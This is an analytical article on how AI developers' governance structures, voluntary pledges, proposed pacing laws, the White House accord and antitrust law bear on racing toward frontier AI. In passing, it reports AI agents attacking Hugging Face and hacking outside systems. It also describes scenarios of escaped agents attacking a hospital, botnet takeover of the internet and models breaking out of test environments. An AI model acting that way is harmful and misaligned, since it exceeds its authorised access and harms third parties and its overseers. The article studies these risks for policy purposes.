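Sarah Kreps, who has also written about the security risks of an AI race, told the Associated Press that the real test of a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit is costly. There are few precedents. Listed public benefit corporations include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, which are much smaller than Anthropic and have never had to decide whether a product might cause a catastrophe. A company can also give up the status. Since 2020, Delaware has required only a majority shareholder vote to do so, unless the company's own rules require more.

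### DeepMind's attempts to become independent

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board, whose members it never named publicly. DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a group of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

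Google had little reason to agree to DeepMind's separation. It owned and funded the laboratory, and in 2019 its parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, which made a later separation even less likely.

DeepMind's founders had also wanted to keep their technology out of military use. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis and another executive explained the new policy, citing global competition for leadership in AI. He may have changed his mind, but an independent DeepMind could have made its own decision.

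Alphabet's profits give Google an advantage that no legal structure can provide. They exceed $100 billion a year, mostly from advertising, so Google could survive a delayed model more easily than a company that depends on selling access to its models. Rose found that less profitable airlines went on to have more accidents, which suggests that this could matter for safety. But Google also fears that AI will replace its search engine, which gives it a reason to hurry despite its profits.

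### Control by one founder

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders can't remove him for delaying a model or releasing one too soon. If a delay reduced Meta's value by $100 billion, he would personally lose about $13 billion, but he could decide the delay was worth it. Meta's changes of position on open weights show how much depends on his judgement.

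Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a status similar to that of a Delaware public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, about 14 months after it was founded, without a public announcement. Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its original purpose. The ease of the change is better evidence of how much the status constrains a company than any change in xAI's behaviour, because xAI was growing so quickly that its practices would have changed anyway.

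The laboratory, now called SpaceXAI, is part of SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches and satellite internet access. That income could help SpaceX survive a delay, but the company has no public-benefit purpose that would require its directors to consider one. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, so some of its revenue depends on a rival's continued demand.

Founder control protects a company from impatient investors but does not restrain the founder. Anthropic combines founder control with a trust, so the founders' power matters most if they and the trustees disagree. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold a majority of its votes, though neither runs the company day to day.

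### A company with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month later. He said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until it had built one. The company said this plan would insulate its work from short-term commercial pressure. With no customers, it has no product launches to rush and no revenue to lose by spending longer on safety.

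The largest reward is still at stake, however. Investors valued the company at $30 billion in March 2025, when it had about 20 employees and no revenue, so they presumably expected an enormous return if it succeeded. In July 2026, Nvidia announced that it planned to invest another $5 billion as part of a partnership meant to increase the company's computing power about tenfold. Staying private and small may make these investors more patient, but they have published no commitment to wait.

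A company that sells nothing also hides its progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals learn that a company has been racing only when it deploys an AI system. A company that planned to deploy nothing before superintelligence could keep rivals uncertain until then, unless it let in outside evaluators. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that his company's plan might change, because people may need to see powerful AI in use to understand it.

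The plan has also depended on Sutskever personally. In the first half of 2025 he refused Meta's offer to buy the company, which might have accepted without him. Gross, then chief executive, left in July to join Meta's laboratory, and Sutskever took over.

| Developer | Who can replace its leaders | Who can enforce a public purpose | Who loses if a release is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Directors whom the Foundation appoints | The Foundation; two attorneys general, under agreed terms | The Foundation, staff and investors |
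| Anthropic | A board with a trust-appointed majority, subject to the employee vote | The trust, through its directors; shareholders, in court | Founders, staff and investors, but not trustees |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Nobody outside Alphabet has a special right to | Alphabet's shareholders, who have other income |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody has a special right to | Zuckerberg and other shareholders |
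| SpaceXAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Nobody has a special right to | Musk and other SpaceX shareholders |
| Safe Superintelligence | Its voting arrangements are private | Nobody is publicly known to have a special right to | Staff and investors, but it has no sales to lose |

### Public and nonprofit laboratories

A public laboratory has no shareholders who want an early release. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the code and details of the training data, so outsiders could examine far more than they can with most open-weight models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in 2014, does the same with its Olmo models.

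Neither organisation competes at the frontier. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million over five years for a project led by the Allen Institute. At its planned rate for 2026, OpenAI would spend that much on computing in a little over a day. These laboratories can train researchers and make AI easier to study, but their restraint does not slow a company that is years ahead. They have also used their freedom from investors to be open rather than to restrict access, which is a reasonable choice for models well behind the most dangerous ones.

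Governments could fund a large joint laboratory. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its staff would have no rival to beat. But the countries involved would have to stop all other such projects, or the laboratory would be one more competitor. One institution would also hold the kind of power that advocates of broad access fear.

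A cautious extra competitor could still help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can leave society better off in some conditions, although in their model, dividing the same resources among more firms usually makes a race more dangerous. An invented example shows how the private firms' response could cancel the benefit. Suppose private firms would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time if they won, and a public laboratory would do so 10% of the time. If the public laboratory has a one-in-three chance of winning and the firms don't change their behaviour, the overall risk falls to 30%. If the firms respond by cutting safety until their risk is 55%, the overall risk returns to 40%.

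The public laboratory would therefore need a realistic chance of winning, and its caution would have to outweigh any extra haste among its rivals. Governments can be impatient too. Even without shareholders, the officials behind a national project intended to beat China would fear coming second.

### What the safety ratings can and can't show

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to slow the development of the most powerful AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 2.67 out of about 4, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. These three were well ahead of xAI (1.17), Z.ai (1.12), Meta (1.10), DeepSeek (1.02) and Alibaba (0.98). No developer got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

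The two companies with special bodies to protect their missions took the top two places in the index. If structure had nothing to do with the order, the chance of this would be 1 in 28. But people who care about safety are more likely to set up such a structure, so their attitudes could explain both the structure and the score. Companies also get some credit in the index for the structure itself, and for publishing policies they might later abandon.

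Google and Meta are both American companies that earn most of their money from advertising and whose founders control the shareholder vote. Yet Google DeepMind scored 0.98 points higher than Meta, a bigger gap than the 0.59 points between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The history and beliefs of the people in charge may therefore matter at least as much as the legal form, though eight companies are too few to separate these causes reliably.

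Researchers would learn more by following one company through a change of structure and comparing it with similar companies that didn't change. OpenAI and xAI have both changed structure, but their models, leaders and rivals were changing at the same time. A case in which trustees or foundation directors overruled an executive who wanted to release a model would be better evidence still, but none is publicly known.

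### Companies that foundations own

Industrial companies have a longer record of foundation control, which can last for generations even at a large, publicly traded company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose origins go back to the 1920s, controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk with about 28% of its shares and 77% of the votes. Many other Danish companies also have a foundation as their main owner. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that such companies kept the same owners for longer than other companies, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and were more likely to survive.

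Denmark's rules help explain this. A foundation there can't simply give up or change its purpose when it gets a better offer, and a public authority supervises it. These safeguards are more like the protection that attorneys general gave OpenAI's nonprofit than like those of a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose purpose is hard for outsiders to enforce.

Lasting control doesn't guarantee caution, however. In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs. The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk thought the company's board had been too slow to respond and pushed for sweeping changes. Seven directors left, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company too. The foundation had overruled the directors to make the company compete harder. Drug regulators still had to approve the company's products, whereas an AI developer's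 foundation might be the only body able to stop a release.

Hansmann and Thomsen studied just over 100 Danish foundation-owned companies in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). Companies performed better financially when the people running the foundation were more separate from those running the business. The study didn't measure safety, but a foundation's directors can probably judge a company's managers more objectively when they don't also manage the company. By that standard OpenAI's arrangement is weak, because nearly all of its Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board in April 2026. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company's management, but they have less power to act on what they see.

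## Agreements to slow down, and the objection that they protect the leading companies

A patient owner or an independent board can hold back only one company. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to help prepare a way to slow all the companies down, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

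*Pacing the Frontier* asks Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that a deliberate slowdown of automated AI research would require, though it doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, governments may not have time to work out inspections and agreements from scratch.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives an early count of 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff, based on rough totals from LinkedIn. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta. SpaceX was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, although OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

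Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and considers AI a threat to human survival, complained that the wording was too weak. The signers wrote about buying time to address "emerging risks", which could mean models breaking out of test environments or machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz thinks they were vague on purpose, so that people who disagree about the danger could all sign. That works for a petition, but a law has to define what would trigger a slowdown, and the signers might not agree on that definition.

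### Amodei's three steps

Amodei offered a more definite plan in his September essay. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Two things changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He still opposes a halt to development, and proposes three steps:

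1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
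3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the plan within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and Washington called it a hoax. Altman had already said on a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported. The other companies gave up little by supporting the plan, because the limits on speed depended on government help that nobody had yet offered.

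Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and has since begun working with them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors have a public authority behind them, and even that may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. An evaluator who can see a problem but can't order the company to fix it has to rely on persuasion or publicity.

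### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In November Amodei proposed a US law based on five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outsiders test the models, and can block both release and internal training.
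3. Every frontier company has embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. A company can't train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The waiting period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an expert agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei, quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without any human involvement or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may soon be able to. AI companies have long used models for routine tasks such as writing code to filter training data, and the wait is his attempt to draw a line between such tasks and recursive self-improvement.

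Research would continue during the wait, because the company could still use its older models. Suppose developing the next generation would take 180 days with the old model and 120 with the new one. If the company had to wait 75 days before using the new model, it could work with the old one until then and finish with the new one in another 70 days. Development would take 145 days, only 25 more than without the rule.

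If the new model could do the whole job in 36 days, the same rule would stretch development to 96 days. A waiting period therefore slows development only a little when AI helps modestly, but a lot when AI is improving itself quickly. This is an advantage over a fixed limit on computing power, which would slow development just as much even if there were no sign of runaway progress.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait would add only about 5 days in the slower case and 11 in the faster one. The company can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

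Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks two weeks is far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI that Anthropic could no longer stop. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would delay that AI by only 84 days. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, which at least overlaps with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

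But Häggström doesn't think Anthropic should make a longer delay depend on its rivals. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever the others do. Supporters of this position call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander has written against it, and Mowshowitz and Buterin have replied to him. They disagree largely about whether one company's exit would slow the others or just remove a relatively careful competitor.

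### Defining the limit and checking it

A law would have to define "significantly greater capabilities". If the threshold were a gain of ten points on some test, a company could train a series of models that each gained eight and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

They would also have to say whose earlier model the new one would be compared with. If the wait applied only to models better than any in existence, only the leader would have to wait, and companies further back could catch up. If it applied to any frontier company that improved greatly on its own last model, the followers would have to wait too.

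Separating safety work from capability research is harder, because a model that finds a faster way to run experiments helps both. An outside evaluator could more easily check that the company was following the rule if the new model were kept on separate machines that capability researchers couldn't use. Anthropic already has restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Parekh. The evaluator would still need to make sure those researchers weren't using code or training data the new model had produced for safety colleagues.

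These checks work only if the evaluator knows about every powerful model a company has. That is one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside the company and risk assessments before it uses a model internally. A regulator that looked only at products would discover a violation after the new model had helped build the next one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, it covers today's frontier models, since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google's Sundar Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of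 control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its potential for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical harm. Companies should also make sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
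4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the problems get fixed.

The board committee could be useful when executives ignore their own staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But a committee is only as independent as its members, and at Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls enough votes to choose the board.

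The accord does not limit the speed of AI development, set penalties or create new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

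Public promises can still have some effect, because investors might sue a company that falsely claimed to have carried out the audits, and employees could cite the accord when they complained. But neither would stop a company from training its next model as fast as it could while following all four layers.

### The United States and China

Progress on Amodei's third step has been slower. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauds this and says the White House also encouraged further cooperation. A hotline could prevent misunderstandings. For example, if American AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, officials could explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an act of war. But the hotline wouldn't require either country to prevent such an accident or slow down afterwards.

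Trump has been unwilling to go further, and on the day of the accord he vowed not to "stifle" AI. Chinese officials distrust a plan that combines cooperation on safety with tighter controls on chips.

Mowshowitz's article suggests that an agreement might need only these two countries at first, because many others would follow them. Verification is the hard part, because neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors work inside its leading developers as employees do. They might accept less intrusive checks, such as counting chips or monitoring how much electricity data centres use. Those checks could reveal a huge training run, but not whether a company was using a new model to improve the next one.

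### What binds anyone now

The rules that carry legal penalties come mainly from elsewhere. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union has its own requirements for the most capable models, but neither set of rules limits how fast companies can develop AI.

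| Measure | Who has accepted it | Does it limit speed? | What happens to a company or country that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Its signers; OpenAI and Anthropic endorse it | No, it is a request for tools | There is nothing to break |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | No | Bad publicity |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic, as an experiment | Slightly | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | Six companies | No | No penalty |
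| US–China hotline | Two governments | No | A diplomatic complaint |
| California and EU laws | Nobody's consent is necessary | No | Fines |
| Amodei's five principles | Nobody; Congress would have to pass a law | Yes | The law would decide |

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the systems that detect misuse, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Like Anthropic's other voluntary measures, the pause applies only to the company itself, which can end it whenever it chooses.

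### When slowing down together is illegal

The leading companies could try to agree on how fast to develop AI without waiting for Congress, but they might break American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to limit output much like an agreement to fix prices, because both leave customers paying more or getting less.

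Suppose three companies each charge $20 a month for a chatbot and agree not to release a better model for six months. Their customers keep paying $20 for an older model, while the companies save the cost of competing to replace it. The companies may be motivated only by safety, but a cartel that wanted to save money would make the same agreement.

Good intentions are not much of a defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this, reasoning that Congress had chosen competition as the general rule and that competitors couldn't excuse themselves from it by arguing that competition was dangerous in their industry.

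Companies have several other legal options. Any of them can slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model. They can generally share information about accidents. They can also jointly ask the government for a law that would limit competition, because the right to petition protects such requests. If a law then limits the pace of AI development, companies that obey it aren't conspiring with each other. Amodei's November plan for legislation therefore avoids much of the legal difficulty in his September plan for coordination.

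On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Altman and the others answered Amodei quickly, which may help the subscribers. But the subscribers would normally have to show that the companies committed to act together, since companies are free to hold the same opinion. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, which would be unexpected if it had agreed to delay new models.

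Even a weak antitrust case can discourage companies from cooperating, because people harmed by an illegal agreement can claim three times their losses. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Both may be right, since companies can probably compare test results without a waiver but would need one to agree on how fast to train models.

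In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to this question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is a precedent from 2014, when the two federal antitrust agencies explained that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking the law. Similar guidance on AI could make the regular meetings under the White House accord legally safer for the companies. But it couldn't authorise them to set a common limit on the pace of AI development, so it would do little to control that pace.

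### The companies asking for restraint are ahead

Antitrust law reflects an old suspicion that businesses calling for less competition are protecting themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, applies this suspicion to Amodei (Karpf, 2026). He agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares on the promise of an enormous market. He questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Twelve days after his article appeared, the White House accord left the companies to regulate themselves.

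A shared limit on the pace of development could preserve the leader's position. Suppose a newcomer is six months behind but improves one and a half times as fast as the leader. Without a limit, the newcomer catches up in a year. If a rule holds both companies to the same pace, the newcomer never catches up. The leader can also sell its current model for longer before paying for a replacement.

Rules cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it, while a company with $100 million spends 20%. Europe's privacy law had a similar effect. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after enforcement began in 2018. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest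 suppliers, so the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. The overall change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators paid the most attention.

Incumbents have also deliberately used safety standards to keep out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential American safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies said they were worried about toxic fumes in a fire, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against the largest of them. Companies that meet regularly to write their own AI safety standards could be tempted to exclude competitors in a similar way.

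Investors in smaller AI companies have long made this argument. Marc Andreessen, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that sincere believers in AI risk were helping executives who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. His firm has an interest in the outcome because it profits when start-ups succeed. The writer Cory Doctorow, who has no such interest, argued in *The real AI fight* (2023) that people who fear superintelligence and people who want to hurry it along share an exaggerated belief in the technology, which draws attention away from the harm companies do now. If he is right, warnings about dangerous AI also promote the technology by making it seem more powerful than it is.

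Chinese commentators make the same argument about countries, describing Amodei's plan as a way to keep China behind. Within the industry, open-weight developers have the most to fear. Under Amodei's second and fifth principles, officials or licensed testers could block a model whose safeguards hadn't kept up with its abilities. Anthropic can respond by monitoring its users, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can't. A rule that applies equally to every developer could therefore block an open model while allowing a closed one with the same abilities.

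Anthropic's critics have noticed that this would suit its business. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic did not sign an open letter about open-weight models in the summer of 2026. Three days later the company published its own position, in which Amodei called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation and warned of attacks using open models. He also wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". That may be true, but a demanding enough safety test could effectively ban the most capable open models.

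### What the critics' argument leaves open

A rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public. When regulators ground dangerous airlines, both passengers and airlines with good safety records benefit. Amodei's sincerity matters less than whether his proposals would reduce the danger more than they reduce useful competition.

Companies that are behind can also benefit from restraint. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, while he was setting up xAI and had no model of his own. In July 2026, leading researchers at Meta, which was not ahead, were among those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If both leaders and followers can gain from a slowdown, a company's position in the race is weak evidence of whether its warnings are true.

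Some of Amodei's proposals would also be odd choices for a company seeking protection. Established businesses often want a single national law that overrides stricter state laws, and immunity from lawsuits if they comply with it. Amodei opposes both in the passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on these points, though he considers Anthropic's idea of responsible practice woefully inadequate.

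The chip export controls that Amodei supports are a better example of self-interest. They help American companies compete with Chinese ones, so Anthropic would want them even if it had no plan to slow down. Its conflict of interest is therefore greatest when it asks for restrictions that burden others but not itself.

### Designs that answer the objections

A speed limit could apply only to models beyond the current frontier, so that the leader in the earlier example would have to slow down while the newcomer carried on. If the leader slowed to half speed, the newcomer would catch up in six months instead of a year. Such a limit would hold back the leading companies most, so their support for it would be good evidence that they were sincere. It would also bring more companies level, which usually makes a race more dangerous, so it would have to be firmly enforced once they reached it.

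Exemptions for small companies are common. In California, the strictest duties under SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts nearly all start-ups. But if the computing needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year, then after three years a company could use a sixty-fourth as many operations to match a model that once needed 10²⁶, and its model would fall below a fixed threshold. Rules based on tests of what a model can do would still cover it, but more small companies would have to have their models tested. The government could pay for the testing.

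| Objection | Design that helps | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leading companies write the rules | A public authority writes and enforces them | Officials may lack expertise, or favour some companies and punish others |
| Nobody can tell whether companies comply | Outside evaluators have employee-like access and report to the authority | Evaluators may depend on the companies for money or future jobs |
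| Newcomers can't afford to comply | Duties begin only above a certain size or capability | A small company may build a dangerous model |
| A slowdown preserves the leader's position | The limit applies first to models beyond the frontier | Rivals draw level and press against the limit |
| Safety tests shut out open models | Officials publish one standard for harm and test open models with their safeguards removed | The most capable open models may still fail |

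Karpf objects to the companies' power over the rules, so having a public authority set them would directly address his concern. Andreessen would still object, because he distrusts the government's power to decide who may compete. Outside evaluators reduce the need to trust either the companies or the government, provided they can publish their findings and don't rely on a single company or agency for their income.

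If open models were tested without their safeguards, as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, developers could publish any model that wouldn't be dangerous once altered. Most open models would probably pass, but one that could help a novice make a biological weapon would fail. Its developer could fairly object that a closed rival with the same knowledge was still on sale. An American rule would also leave Chinese developers free to publish such a model. If they did, Meta would lose users to Moonshot or Z.ai, and the weights would be available anyway.
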